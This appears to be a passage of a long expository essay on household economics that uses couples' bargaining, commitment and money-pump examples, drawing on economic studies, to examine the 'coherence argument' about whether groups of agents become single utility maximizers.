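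Suppose a couple grows 100 sacks of grain a year, of which she gets 40. If he took over some of her land, they would grow 106. In the first year, she could get 42 sacks and he could get 64. But by the second year the land would be his and she would have less say, so her share might fall to 35 sacks. Over the two years she would get 77 sacks if she gave up the land and 80 if she kept it, so she keeps it. Both could do better if he could commit to giving her 42 sacks every year.

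Apps and Rees wanted this idea to be testable. In their model, the wife's influence depends on how much land she controls. The household can keep the present division of land, or change it to grow more now but reduce her influence later. Keeping the division can be the better choice if her loss of influence would last long enough. To refute the model, a researcher would have to show that the household should have changed the division even after accounting for that loss.

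They worked through an example in which the couple bargains and each partner can fall back on what their own land produces. A plot is half as productive with her labor as with his, and doubling its size raises its output by about 41%. Total output is then highest when she has 20% of the land. If she has less than that, the model can't explain why they don't move some of his land to her. If she has between 20% and 80%, it can explain why they don't move some of hers to him, as long as her loss of influence would last long enough.

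This test is rather easy for the households in Burkina Faso to pass. According to the evidence, wives there had too much land for the labor and manure they used on it, which is the case the model can explain. The objection is still a good one, but refuting it in this example would take unusual data.

Whether such a household counts as wasteful depends on which alternatives count as available. If the husband can't make a promise his wife can rely on, then the arrangement with 106 sacks isn't available, and the couple hasn't chosen a dominated plan. That would support using the household as a counterexample to the coherence argument. But a single farmer with both plots would grow the 106 sacks without needing a promise, so the couple still grows less than that farmer would because they have separate preferences.

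The objection is less convincing for American pensions. A wife who saves in her husband's account already has some legal protection if they divorce, and the couple could sign an agreement to give her more. She may still want control of the money while they are married, or not know the law. But the objection doesn't apply to people who gave up money by accident and changed their minds as soon as somebody told them.

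### Why spending surveys find less waste

Most tests on spending surveys have found no sign of waste, but they often couldn't have detected it, as the previous section explained. A simpler reason the two kinds of study can disagree is that spending tests take the household's total spending as given and look at how the household divides it. A couple that misses $757 of employer match has less money in retirement but may still divide what it has efficiently. A farming family can do the same with a harvest 6% smaller than it could have been.

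Rangel and Thomas found that the same households failed the farm test and passed the spending test. They concluded that farm tests are misleading. But the households could also have been wasteful in farming and efficient in spending. The pension study makes this more believable, because it found waste that hidden differences in soil can't explain.

Differences in stakes don't seem to explain much. American couples missed the match just as often when they had thousands of dollars to lose, and if the estimates from Burkina Faso are right, families there lost grain they badly needed.

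Information probably explains more. Partners can usually see what is in the kitchen, but may know nothing about the match that the other's employer offers. Among couples in which both spouses had the same match, 25.4% missed some of it when they worked for different employers, compared with 15.2% when they worked for the same one. Sharing an employer may make it easier to notice that the two accounts are part of one decision, though such couples may differ in other ways.

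Control could matter even when both partners know all the facts. Couples are likely to waste resources when their choices affect their future influence, like the partners who both worked extra hours to gain more say. Buying rice instead of bread this week hardly affects who will have more say next year, but giving up a field or saving in someone else's name might. In the pension survey, about 14% of both women and men deliberately gave up matching contributions when the best plan was to put everything in their own account. When the best plan was to put everything in their spouse's account, 25% of men and 32% of women did so.

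## Whether an efficient household can lose to its own inconsistency

The couple who sold her bicycle for £90 and bought it back for £100 may have been efficient in each week, but not over the two weeks. Most tests of the collective model check only for *within-period efficiency*, which is Pareto efficiency in each period taken alone. *Efficiency over time* is stricter because it applies the same standard to the whole plan, including what the couple will do in different circumstances.

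### The right baskets in the wrong months

Suppose the couple with the January and February baskets, in which A drinks only coffee and B only tea, now has £100 a month, double their earlier budget. A's Pareto weight is 0.2 in January and 0.8 in February. With logarithmic utilities, the couple spends a share of the budget equal to that weight on coffee.

| | Coffee price | Tea price | Coffee bought | Tea bought | Cost | Cost of the other month's basket |
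|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | £1 | £2 | 20 | 40 | £100 | £80 |
| February | £2 | £1 | 40 | 20 | £100 | £80 |

Neither month's choice is wasteful by itself, since more coffee would have meant less tea. But if the couple had swapped the two baskets, A would have had 40 units of coffee in January and 20 in February, instead of 20 and then 40. The order makes no difference to either partner if both care equally about the two months and each one's total utility is the sum of the monthly utilities. The swap would have saved them £40 of their £200.

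They could then have spent the £40 on more coffee and tea. With a weight of 0.5 in both months, they would have bought 50 units of coffee and 25 of tea in January, and 25 of coffee and 50 of tea in February. Both partners would have been better off, because this is 25% more than the swapped baskets, so the couple's plan was dominated even though their choice in each month was efficient.

Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, use almost the same numbers to show how an outsider with some tea in stock could profit. In January, the outsider sells the couple their basket for £100 and buys the February basket for £80. In February, the outsider does the reverse. This brings in £40 and leaves the outsider's stock unchanged. They also restate an older result that a buyer's choices allow no such profit if and only if the buyer could have been maximizing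 the sum of one fixed utility function over all periods, with total spending held constant.

The word "pump" is a little misleading, because the outsider trades at market prices and could have made the same £40 by trading with anybody. The couple overpaid by £40, but nobody necessarily took that money from them.

A single person with a fixed utility function can overpay in the same way. Suppose someone buys 10 units of coffee at £1 and then, after a bonus at work, 20 units at £2. They would have saved £10 by buying the 20 units first, but perhaps they couldn't borrow the money. Their choices fit any utility function that ranks more coffee above less. So a loss of this kind doesn't prove that the buyer has more than one set of preferences.

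### A loss without any change in prices

Now suppose coffee and tea both cost £1 in both months, and A's weight rises from 0.3 to 0.7. The couple buys 30 units of coffee and 70 of tea in the first month, and 70 of coffee and 30 of tea in the second. Both baskets cost £100 in either month, so swapping them saves nothing.

The couple still loses. In January, A has 30 units and would give up two units in February for one more now. B has 70 units in January and 30 in February, so B wants to trade in the other direction. Each would prefer 50 units every month. Even a steady 45.8 units a month would be as good for each of them as 30 in one month and 70 in the other, because 45.8 times 45.8 is about 30 times 70. Someone who arranged the steady plan and made sure both partners kept to it could therefore charge them about £8.35 out of every £100 without making either of them worse off.

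An economist who saw only the couple's purchases would find no inconsistency, because a single person who likes coffee and tea equally could have made the same purchases.

### A dealer with no competitors

An outsider who arranges the steady plan for a fee leaves the couple no worse off than before, but an outsider could also make them worse off. Suppose the couple gets 50 units of each drink every month instead of cash, and can trade them with only one dealer. In January, when B has more influence, the dealer offers 19 units of tea for 20 of coffee. The couple accepts because B's gain counts for more than A's loss. In February, when A has more influence, the dealer offers 19 units of coffee for 20 of tea, and they accept again.

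Over the two months, the couple has had 99 units of each drink instead of 100. A and B have each had 30 units in one month and 69 in the other, which both like less than 50 and 50. This is a money pump in the full sense, even though the couple never wastes anything within a month. Given their weights, they would accept a loss of up to 7.9 units a month, so the dealer could take much more.

Competition would stop this, because a second dealer could offer 19.5 units. Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, proved a general result of this kind for consumers whose preferences are inconsistent over time. In a competitive market, no consumer makes a series of trades that simply leaves them with less than they started with, although a monopolist could exploit them. Even with competition, the couple would trade at fair prices and still end up with 30 and 70 units instead of a steady 50.

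However, markets don't always protect people. In an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that when trading is costly, such losses are plausible only for people who misjudge their own future behavior. In *Money Pumps in the Market*, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008) studied people who decide whether to buy a lottery by asking one earlier buyer how it turned out. They showed that such people can be exploited in a market through speculation in an asset with no value of its own.

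A standard objection to money pumps is that an agent who sees the later trades coming can refuse the first one. *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* answers with a pump designed to work on agents who look ahead. Looking ahead is not enough to protect the couple in any case. If B turns down the dealer in January, B gets 50 units of tea instead of 69, and A can still accept the dealer's offer in February, so B would need to know that A will refuse too.

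### Why the weight has to stay constant

In both examples, the loss came from a change in the weight. We can see why by asking how much one more pound is worth to each partner:

1. Within a month, an efficient couple moves money between the partners until a further pound would add as much to the weighted sum in one partner's hands as in the other's. So m times the value of a pound to A equals (1 − m) times its value to B.
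2. The value of a pound to B, divided by its value to A, is therefore m/(1 − m). In the example without price changes, this ratio is 0.43 in January and 2.33 in February.
3. If the ratio differs between two months, both partners can gain from a loan. B gives A a pound in January, when it is worth more to A, and A gives it back in February, when it is worth more to B.

Such a loan is possible unless the weight stays constant. The same reasoning applies to uncertain events. If a coin toss decided each month who got 70 units and who got 30, both partners would prefer a guaranteed 50.

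This conclusion assumes that the partners agree on how likely future events are and are equally patient. It also assumes that each extra pound is worth less to a person than the one before, which economists call *risk aversion* when outcomes are uncertain. Finally, it assumes that each partner's utility over the whole plan is the sum of separate utilities for each period.

If the partners disagree about probabilities, a changing weight can be efficient. Suppose A thinks their football team has a 70% chance of winning the cup, and B thinks it has a 30% chance. They can agree to give A 70 of the 100 units if the team wins and 30 if it loses, with the rest going to B. Both prefer this bet to 50 units for certain, so the same lopsided baskets that were wasteful before are now efficient.

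Differences in patience have a similar effect. Suppose A cares half as much about next month as about this one, while B cares about both equally. If they start with equal weights, the efficient plan gives A 50 units now and about 33 next month. When next month comes, A will want to renegotiate. Couples can therefore seem inconsistent over time even if each partner is consistent. *Consume now or later?* reports that limited differences in patience within households could explain the choices of 98.4% of its sample.

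The argument depends on A being risk-averse. If every unit is worth the same to A, then 30 and 70 are as good as 50 and 50. The argument also fails if the periods aren't separate, for instance if A enjoys coffee less after a month of drinking a lot of it.

Finally, a couple may be unable to keep to a constant weight. Chiappori and Mazzocco describe a model in which partners know everything relevant about each other but can't commit to staying. The weight changes only when one partner would otherwise do better by leaving, and only by enough to make that partner stay. Suppose A gets a job offer in February and would be as well off alone as with 60 units at home. A's weight then has to rise from 0.5 to 0.6, whatever the couple agreed in January, but no further.

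In this model, a small raise doesn't change anyone's influence. Chiappori and Mazzocco think even a single payment worth half a year's income would rarely change it if the alternative to agreement is divorce. This might help explain why it mattered so little in Kenya whether the husband or wife received the grant.

### What this does to the counterexample

An efficient household whose weight never changes has one fixed utility function over what it buys. So when the assumptions above hold and the partners can commit, a couple can't avoid waste over time without having a single utility function, which is what the counterexample requires it to do.

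Some of the evidence against income pooling is compatible with a constant weight. A wife who had more money when she married may have more say for the rest of the marriage. Surveys comparing her family with others would then show that who has the money matters, even though her household has acted like one person since the wedding. The British evidence is harder to reconcile with a constant weight, because there families bought different things after a *change* in who got the money, but it could still fit if the partners had agreed in advance to respond that way.

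The counterexample is stronger if one of the assumptions fails. A couple who bet on the football are efficient, yet they divide their spending differently when the team wins than when it loses. They maximize one fixed function of their whole plan, but that function is not the expected utility of a person with a single set of beliefs and unchanging tastes. A couple who can't commit may also have no better plan available, like the farming couple who couldn't rely on each other's promises. It is disputed whether the parts of a group would agree on a binding contract, and *Household Intertemporal Behaviour* (Mazzocco 2007) rejected the hypothesis that real couples are fully committed to their plans.

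### The money pump index

*The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) proposed an index of how much real households could lose to their own inconsistency. For a set of choices that no fixed utility function fits, the index is the amount an outsider could earn by buying the same baskets in a cheaper order, divided by what the household spent. For the couple in the first example, this is £40 divided by £200, or 20%.

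They applied the index to the food purchases of 494 households at four American supermarkets between 1991 and 1993, divided into 26 four-week periods. At some point, 396 of these households made contradictory choices. The average index was about 6%, or roughly $12.80 for a household that spent the average $213 a month.

The index covers only the periods involved in a contradiction, so the 6% is not a share of the households' whole food budgets. The median household had two contradictory pairs among the 325 possible pairs of periods. Even if those two pairs covered four different periods, 6% of spending in four periods out of 26 is less than 1% of the two-year total. This figure could be too low, because Lanier and colleagues count some losses that the index leaves out, such as the coffee buyer's.

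Even these small losses may not be real, because the researchers knew the shelf price but not always what the customer paid after using a coupon. When they allowed for price errors of the size coupons could cause, none of the contradictions was large enough to reject the hypothesis that the household was consistent. They point out that their test rarely rejects this hypothesis, but even when they assumed errors a fifth as large, it rejected only about 5% of cases.

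Shifts in influence between partners should raise the index. Echenique and colleagues show that if a household switches between two utility functions, even a small price change can produce a contradiction, and that the index is higher the more the two sets of purchases differ. But the index was higher in smaller households. If disagreements between members were the main cause, we would expect the opposite, because people who live alone have nobody to disagree with.

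These results suggest that families lose little by buying groceries in the wrong order. They don't show how much partners lose when their shares go up and down at steady prices, because the index for such a couple is zero. Large conflicts are also less likely to show up in grocery purchases than in decisions about savings or land.

### What an exploiter would need

Echenique and colleagues call their outsider a fictional character, and they take no position on whether real outsiders would drive inconsistent buyers out of the market. Like anyone trying to exploit a divided company board, a real exploiter of the coffee and tea couple would have to know the pattern and hold the right goods. The goods would have to keep from one month to the next, and storing and reselling them would have to cost less than the profit. No competitor could be making the couple a better offer, and the couple would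 have to go on trading without noticing that they kept buying back what they had just sold.

For an outsider trying to profit from a household's inconsistency, knowing the pattern of its purchases may be the easiest part. Lanier and colleagues proved that in the long run, an outsider who knows only how often each set of prices and each basket occurs can earn as much per period as one who foresees every purchase. The calculations needn't be an obstacle either. In a comment on the index, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues (2013) showed that a computer can efficiently find the cycle of trades that is most profitable relative to spending, even though 26 periods allow about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles. A supermarket with loyalty cards has all the data it would need, but it usually charges every customer the same price, and its customers can shop elsewhere.

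*Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, a forum post, reports a search for cases that found only near misses, such as overdraft fees. It suggests some reasons why real cases are rare. The right conditions may seldom occur, the gain from each trade may be too small, or people may be good at spotting this kind of trick. These are guesses, but they fit the small sums in the grocery data.

### Wasteful, exploitable and exploited

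A household is *wasteful* if its members could all do better under another plan that is available to them. It is *exploitable* if somebody could lead it to a sure loss with offers it would accept, and *exploited* if somebody actually does. Versions of the couple whose weight moves between 0.3 and 0.7 show how these can come apart:

| Couple | Wasteful | Exploitable | Exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
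| Could agree to equal shares but don't; many dealers | Yes | No | No |
| Could agree to equal shares but don't; one dealer, who hasn't noticed the pattern | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can't rely on each other's promises; one dealer, who has noticed | No | Yes | Yes |

The couple in the last row loses drinks to the dealer, but they aren't wasteful, because refusing the dealer in both months would require a promise that neither partner can rely on. Anyone who says the household is a counterexample to step 1 because it has no better plan available still has to explain why this loss doesn't count.

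Step 2 depends on whether anything pushes a household to change. A dealer who takes 7.9 units a month gives the couple a reason to look for a way to trust each other. Without a dealer, they lose about as much through their uneven shares, but no one collects the loss, so they may never notice it.

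## Studies of saving and risk over time

To be efficient over time, a couple usually has to keep its Pareto weight constant. Whether real couples do this depends on how firmly they can commit to a plan. Economists test this by studying what happens in a marriage when one partner's fortunes change.

### Three degrees of commitment

Suppose A and B each earn £30,000 a year when they marry, and they start with equal weights. With logarithmic utilities, each partner's share of the spending equals their weight, so they split it evenly. A's pay rises to £50,000 in the second year and falls back to £30,000 in the third, while B's pay stays the same throughout.

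Under *full commitment*, the couple agreed at the wedding to share all their income, and they stick to it. A still gets half in the second year, which is now £40,000 of £80,000.

Under *no commitment*, they renegotiate every year. If influence follows earnings, A gets 62.5% in the second year and 50% again in the third.

Under *limited commitment*, the partners keep to their agreement unless one of them would do better by leaving. Suppose A, on the higher salary, would leave if offered less than 55%. B would rather give up five points than lose A, so A's share rises to 55%. It stays there in the third year, although A's pay has fallen, because B still prefers 45% to living alone.

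| A's share of spending | Year 1 | Year 2 (A earns more) | Year 3 (A's pay falls back) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full commitment | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Limited commitment | 50% | 55% | 55% |
| No commitment | 50% | 62.5% | 50% |

A researcher can tell the three cases apart by checking which raises affect the spouses' shares. With full commitment, no raise after the wedding does. With no commitment, only the current raise does. With limited commitment, an old raise can still affect the shares years later, but a raise too small to make either spouse consider leaving has no effect.

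### American and Japanese couples

Mazzocco built the first test of full commitment, using American data on what whole households consumed. He worked out how a couple's spending should change from one period to the next with and without full commitment. The equations with full commitment are a special case of those without it, and the data didn't fit that special case. But his test couldn't distinguish limited commitment from none, because a current raise can move the weight in both.

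Japan has better data for this purpose, from a survey that asks how much a household spends on the wife, the husband and the whole family, and how the couple use their time. Lise and Yamada (2019), in *Household Sharing and Commitment*, found a pattern that fits limited commitment. When one partner's pay turned out better than expected, the weight moved in that partner's favor. It moved after large surprises but not small ones, and twice as much in the year before a divorce.

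The shifts were small, though. By Lise and Yamada's estimates, about 78% of the variation in weights was between one couple and another, mostly because of differences that already existed when they married. Only 22% came from changes within couples. Only those changes count against a constant weight, however unequal the partners were. (They often were unequal. Even when both had the same wage, the household spent about half as much on the wife's private consumption as on the husband's.)

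The 22% corresponds to a typical movement of about 8% in a wife's weight, say from 0.40 to 0.43. If utilities are logarithmic, each partner would lose at most about 0.3% of their spending from movements of that size. The coffee and tea couple, whose weight moved between 0.3 and 0.7, lost more than 8% of their spending. The true loss in Japan could be higher, since the estimated weights move only for reasons that the model includes, such as unexpected pay.

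Ignacio Belloc, also using Japanese data, found a similar result for inheritances. When someone received an inheritance, their partner's consumption fell. A constant weight can't easily explain this, because a richer couple should be able to give both partners more.

### His crops and her crops

Husbands and wives in Côte d'Ivoire farm separate plots and tend to grow different crops, which need rain at different times, so a season can be bad for her and good for him. Under full commitment, the couple would share the loss, and what they bought would depend on the total harvest but not on whose crop had failed.

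Duflo and Udry (2004), in *Intrahousehold Resource Allocation in Côte d'Ivoire*, compared rainfall patterns that had the same effect on a household's total spending but affected different crops. What households bought depended on which crops the rain had helped. Duflo and Udry rejected complete insurance between partners even for weather that everyone could observe, so the failure can't be due only to partners hiding bad luck from each other.

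Men grow almost all the yams, but strong social norms restrict how they can spend the profits. Duflo and Udry found that extra yam income went to food and education, not to private goods such as alcohol and tobacco. Spending depended on which crop the money came from as well as on who earned it, which doesn't fit the idea that whoever earns more gets more say. As in Macedonia, families may earmark money by its source, so part of the result may have little to do with bargaining.

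Full commitment might still be realistic in some rural societies. Botosaru, Muris and Pendakur (2021), in *Identification of Time-Varying Transformation Models with Fixed Effects*, assume it for couples in rural Bangladesh. They cite Chiappori and Mazzocco's argument that where divorce would leave spouses much worse off, a threat to leave is less believable, so couples may renegotiate less often. That is a reason to expect constant weights, but Botosaru, Muris and Pendakur don't use their data to check for them.

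### Changes in divorce law

A new divorce law can change the balance of power between spouses without changing either one's pay. Suppose a state that required both partners' consent to divorce starts letting either one end the marriage alone. With full commitment, couples who married under the old law would behave as before. With limited commitment, the law affects couples in which one partner can now do better by leaving, and with no commitment it may affect every couple.

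Voena (2015) studied such laws with a model of limited commitment, and Fernández and Wong (2017) used a model of no commitment. Theloudis, Velilla and colleagues (2023), in *Commitment and the Dynamics of Household Labor Supply*, point out that conclusions from studies like these depend on the kind of commitment they assume. Even when a model of limited commitment describes couples' responses to a law very well, another model might describe them at least as well.

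### Old raises and working hours

Theloudis and his coauthors designed a test that can distinguish all three cases. They reasoned that a partner with more influence will use some of it to work less, so if B gets a raise and gains influence, A should work more. The raise also makes the couple richer, which would usually let A work less, so they controlled for income and wealth. They then checked whether past raises still affected how much people worked.

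One study used a survey that interviewed American couples every two years from 1999 to 2019, and counted only changes in pay that characteristics such as age and education didn't predict. People worked less if they had received an unexpected raise two years earlier. Husbands worked more if their wives had received one. The effect of a husband's earlier raise on his wife's work was too small to distinguish from chance. The study rejected both full commitment and no commitment.

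How long a shift in influence lasts is less clear. With limited commitment, it should last until someone again has a reason to leave. When Theloudis and colleagues assumed that the effects of all raises fade at the same rate, only about 1.5% of a change in the weight remained at the next survey, almost as if couples bargained afresh each time. When they dropped that assumption, a wife's old raise reduced her husband's weight by almost as much as a new one did. Both estimates have wide margins of error.

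Couples also differed a lot, and many showed no sign that the weight changed. The test can't distinguish couples who have separate preferences and a fixed weight from couples who have a single utility function, but the distinction matters little for the coherence argument.

### Fifteen European countries

Chiappori, Theloudis and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment and the dynamics of household labor supply*, repeated the exercise with data on 39,804 European households. They rejected full commitment in nine of fifteen countries at the usual 5% significance level, and in Hungary and Spain only at the looser 10% level.

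In the other four, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Slovakia and the United Kingdom, they could not reject a constant weight. About half the time, chance alone would produce effects as large as those in the British data. But they could not reject the no-commitment model in these countries either, so the data may be too weak to distinguish the two. The British and Slovak estimates pointed toward limited commitment. In Bulgaria and Cyprus, a woman's past raise seemed to reduce her influence, which doesn't fit any of the bargaining models.

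The European study could also reject limited commitment. If a wife's raise led her to work more later, with the couple's wealth held constant, that would contradict full commitment, no commitment and limited commitment. It would contradict limited commitment because a raise is supposed to increase her influence, which should lead her to work less. Earlier researchers might have ruled out only the first two and concluded that limited commitment was the only case left.

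No country failed this test at the 5% level, and only Greece came close. Passing is limited evidence, however, because an effect of zero also passes, so a country of perfectly committed couples would usually pass too. The better evidence comes from Austria, Italy, Luxembourg and Romania, where past raises reduced the working hours of both men and women. The effects were modest in most countries, where a 10% raise in one year changed a person's hours the next year by at most about 1% through the shift in influence.

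Both studies left out couples who separated before the researchers had three rounds of data on them, and couples in which only one partner worked. The missing couples presumably include some whose commitment broke down completely.

### Partners who differ in patience

A couple can also abandon a plan when nothing unexpected has happened and neither partner has changed their mind. Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv showed in 2015 that this can happen when partners discount the future at different rates.

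Suppose again that A is impatient and cares half as much about each year as about the year before, while B cares equally about all years. They can take a small holiday next year, worth 10 to each of them at the time, or a large one the year after, worth 13. They always choose the option with the higher average utility.

| | Small holiday: A, B, average | Large holiday: A, B, average |
|---|---|---|
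| Seen from this year | 5, 10, **7.5** | 3.25, 13, **8.125** |
| Seen from next year | 10, 10, **10** | 6.5, 13, **9.75** |

This year they plan to take the large holiday, but next year they will switch to the small one. Neither person's preference changes, since A has always preferred the small holiday and B the large one. While both holidays are far away, A cares little about either, so B's preference decides. When the small holiday is close, A cares about it as much as B does, so they switch.

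A travel agent could make money from this. If the couple starts with a booking for the small holiday, they will pay a small fee this year to change to the large one, and another next year to change back. They end up with their original booking after paying two fees, so both are worse off than if they had left it alone. This is a money pump, and it works on a couple who give each other equal weight in every decision.

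Data from Spain suggest that real couples may have this problem. Aguiar and Kashaev (2017), in *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error*, tested whether people's spending fitted a consistent plan with a constant rate of discounting, allowing for mistakes in what they reported. It did for people living alone, but not for couples. They concluded that the couples' inconsistency comes from combining two people's preferences. The explanation in *Consume now or later?*, differences in patience, fits data from the same survey. As with the Russian couples, comparing couples with single people assumes that single people behave much as each partner would alone.

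### Partners who share their savings

Even equally patient partners can fail to keep to a plan if they share their money. *Time-Consistent Individuals, Time-Inconsistent Households* (Hertzberg, 2026) models a couple in which each partner can spend from the common savings and neither can control what the other spends. Each cares about the other slightly less than about themselves.

Suppose each partner gives their own consumption a weight of 0.7 and the other's 0.3. If A spends a pound on clothes for himself, it is worth 0.7 to him. If he saves it, the couple will later spend 50p on each of them, which is worth 0.35 plus 0.15, or 0.5. Saving is therefore worth about 71% as much to A as it would be if he could keep the saved pound for himself. B faces the same choice, so both spend too much. Things they enjoy together, such as a sofa, don't create this temptation, because they share the benefit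 whether they buy now or later.

In Hertzberg's main example, the couple live for 50 years on the wealth they start with, and 40% of what they value is shared. If they start with £500,000, the best plan would be to spend about £27,100 every year. Instead, they spend about £33,200 in the first year and have less than £13,900 to spend in each of the last five years.

Hertzberg measures the damage as the largest share of their wealth the couple would give up at the start to be able to commit to the best plan. That share is 3.54%, or £17,700. If they paid more, no division of the remaining money would leave both partners at least as well off as they would be without commitment. The share rises as the partners become more selfish and falls as they come to value shared things more, for instance when they have a child. Hertzberg calculated it from assumed preferences, and nobody has measured it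 in real couples.

In Hertzberg's example, separate bank accounts help only a little, leaving about 85% or more of the original cost. A partner who saves more may end up paying a larger share of the rent, and one who saves less may hope that the other will help out. The couple also lose some of their protection against bad luck.

Because the partners in this couple act separately, they also spend too little on shared things within each year, so they aren't a pure case of a group that is efficient within each period but inconsistent over time. If they valued only private goods, that problem would disappear but the overspending would remain.

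### Ways to make a plan stick

Some laws and customs make it harder for one partner to break a plan. In the United States, the Retirement Equity Act of 1984 requires married people to get their spouse's consent before withdrawing or borrowing money from certain retirement plans. Hertzberg cites a 2005 study by Aura, which found that households saved more after the law took effect. This finding fits his model, but the law may also have given more influence to whichever partner already wanted to save more.

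In poorer countries, many people join savings clubs whose members pay in regularly and take turns receiving the whole pot. Money in the club is out of a partner's reach until the member's turn comes. Others hide their savings. In a 2006 survey, half of Japanese wives said they had savings their husbands didn't know about. Hiding money may protect it from a partner's overspending, but it also makes planning together harder.

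In Hertzberg's model, a much richer partner also commits by giving the other some wealth at the start, even though waiting would allow a more informed decision. The gift makes a later rescue less likely, so the other partner has more reason to save.

Requiring both partners' consent would also protect the couple booking a holiday. A would refuse to change a booking for the small one, and B would refuse to change a booking for the large one, so the travel agent would never collect both fees. The same rule protected Wentworth's pizza committee. But the rule may hold a couple to an agreement that no longer suits their circumstances, and it doesn't protect against a partner who can leave.

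### Efficiency within the limits of a marriage

The evidence is mostly against full efficiency over time. American, Japanese and Ivorian data all reject it, as do data from most of the European countries. In most of the cases where a constant weight was not rejected, the data had little power to reject it. The evidence for efficiency within a single period is stronger but mixed. Many spending studies are consistent with it, but the pension study found clear waste.

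A couple with limited commitment falls between the other two kinds. They choose the best plan that gives neither partner a reason to leave, so they are efficient given that both are free to do so. The relative weight on each partner's preferences still changes over time, so no fixed utility function describes the couple. The counterexample to the coherence argument requires this kind of household, which so far fits the data better than the other two.

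However, the evidence for it comes from whether working hours rise or fall after a raise, and none of these studies tested whether the couples had overlooked a better plan that both would have kept to. A couple could respond to raises exactly as the model predicts and still miss out on an employer's pension match every year.

How much couples lose from imperfect commitment also matters for step 2 of the coherence argument, which assumes that agents are under pressure to remove their inconsistencies. Hertzberg's couple would gain a lot by finding a way to commit. If the Japanese couples lost only about 0.3% of their spending to shifts in influence between spouses, they may never have noticed a reason to look for one.

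## The dispute over whether groups of agents become single utility maximizers

A couple can usually do better by agreeing on a constant Pareto weight and keeping to it, and a couple who did so would act like one person. AI safety researchers have argued about a more general claim, that any group of agents who want different things will gain by making binding agreements until the group maximizes one utility function. If that is right, a household is a counterexample to the coherence argument only until its members find a good enough contract.

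### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi published the best-known result about groups and utility functions in 1955. It rests on three assumptions:

1. Each member maximizes expected utility, and they all agree on the probabilities.
2. The group also maximizes expected utility, using the same probabilities.
3. The group respects unanimity. If every member is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group, and if every member prefers one of them, so does the group.

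It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with weights that never change.

In a group with two members, A and B, the third assumption means that the group's utility for any result depends only on A's and B's utilities for it. If a fair coin decides between two results, A's expected utility is the average of A's utilities for the two results, and the same is true of B and the group. So any option that gives A and B each the average of their own utilities for two results must also give the group the average of its utilities for those results. Similar reasoning works for any other odds. The group's utility must therefore be a weighted sum of A's and B's utilities, possibly plus a constant that doesn't affect choices.

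Second, the theorem assumes that the group is already coherent. It therefore describes what a coherent group must be like but gives no reason to expect a group to be coherent.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) proves a version without that assumption, for a robot that acts for two people and can choose between plans at random. If the two people agree on all the probabilities, the robot's plan is Pareto efficient exactly when it maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. Random choice makes the set of achievable utility pairs convex, so every efficient plan maximizes the sum for some pair of weights.

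Here coherence is a conclusion, but it follows only if the whole plan is efficient, including what the robot will do in every possible event. This requires efficiency over time as well as within each period, and most of the evidence on couples counts against efficiency over time.

### Committees in which every member has a veto

Wentworth's pizza committee neither ranks pepperoni against mushroom nor is indifferent between them. Its preferences have a *gap*, which makes them *incomplete*. Suppose the committee has a pepperoni pizza and somebody offers to swap it for a mushroom pizza with a free drink. An indifferent agent would accept, since the drink breaks the tie. The committee may still refuse, because the member who wants pepperoni may care more about the topping than the drink.

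In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth also argued the converse. If preferences over a finite number of options never run in a circle, then some committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto has exactly those preferences, even if they leave some pairs of options unranked. Wentworth left open whether this holds when outcomes are uncertain. In *The shape of incomplete preferences*, Nau proves a related result for that case, using a set of expected utilities rather than a single one to represent the agent's preferences.

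A single AI system with gaps in its preferences could therefore look just like a committee from outside. Either one stays in its current state when it has no preference between that state and an alternative, so where it ends up depends on where it started. Wentworth saw no reason why this would be a disadvantage under competition or natural selection, since an agent's history as such doesn't usually affect how it fares under either.

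### A contract that fills the gaps

Wentworth later changed his mind. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that a committee with gaps follows a dominated plan after all, because its members could have signed a contract that made them both better off. In their example, John and David share a pizza and have these utilities:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
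|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

They get three offers to swap their current pizza for another, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni.

Under the contract, John gives up the first veto and David gives up the second, so they can move from mushroom to anchovy and then to pepperoni. To make sure neither is made worse off by the deal, they can let a random draw decide whether a promise applies.

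Suppose they start with cheese, and each offer is equally likely to be mushroom, pepperoni, anchovy or sausage. There are 64 equally likely sequences of three offers, and the table shows how many of them end with each pizza:

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage | David's average utility | John's average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 4 | 14 | 9 | 37 | 3.23 | 3.23 |
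| Both promises always apply | 1 | 19 | 7 | 37 | 3.25 | 3.34 |
| John's always applies, David's has a two-thirds chance | 1 | 17 | 9 | 37 | 3.28 | 3.28 |

With the contract in the last row, they get anchovy and sausage as often as before. The only change is that three of the 64 sequences now end with pepperoni instead of mushroom. Both of them prefer pepperoni, so keeping the vetoes was a dominated plan.

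The contract also gives the pair a utility function. If David's promise applies, they rank the pizzas in the order sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. If it doesn't, pepperoni and anchovy tie for second. This fits Harsanyi's theorem, since the contract in the last row maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, with two thirds of the weight on David's and one third on John's. With those weights, pepperoni and anchovy are worth the same, so a random draw can decide between them.

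Wentworth and Lorell generalize from this example that a contract of this kind can help whenever a group prefers one option to another but has no preference between a third option and either of them. If no three options fit this pattern, a utility function already describes the group's choices. They conclude that a group will keep signing contracts until it is a utility maximizer.

They present this as a sketch, not a rigorous proof, and point out several problems with it. John and David ignore the future whenever they consider an offer, but think ahead when they sign the contract. They also need to agree on which offers are likely, and their bargaining could break down.

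The promises must also be binding. Once John has let them swap mushroom for anchovy, David would rather keep the anchovy than let John have pepperoni, so if John can't rely on David's promise, he may do better not to sign. Couples who can't commit to a constant weight have the same problem.

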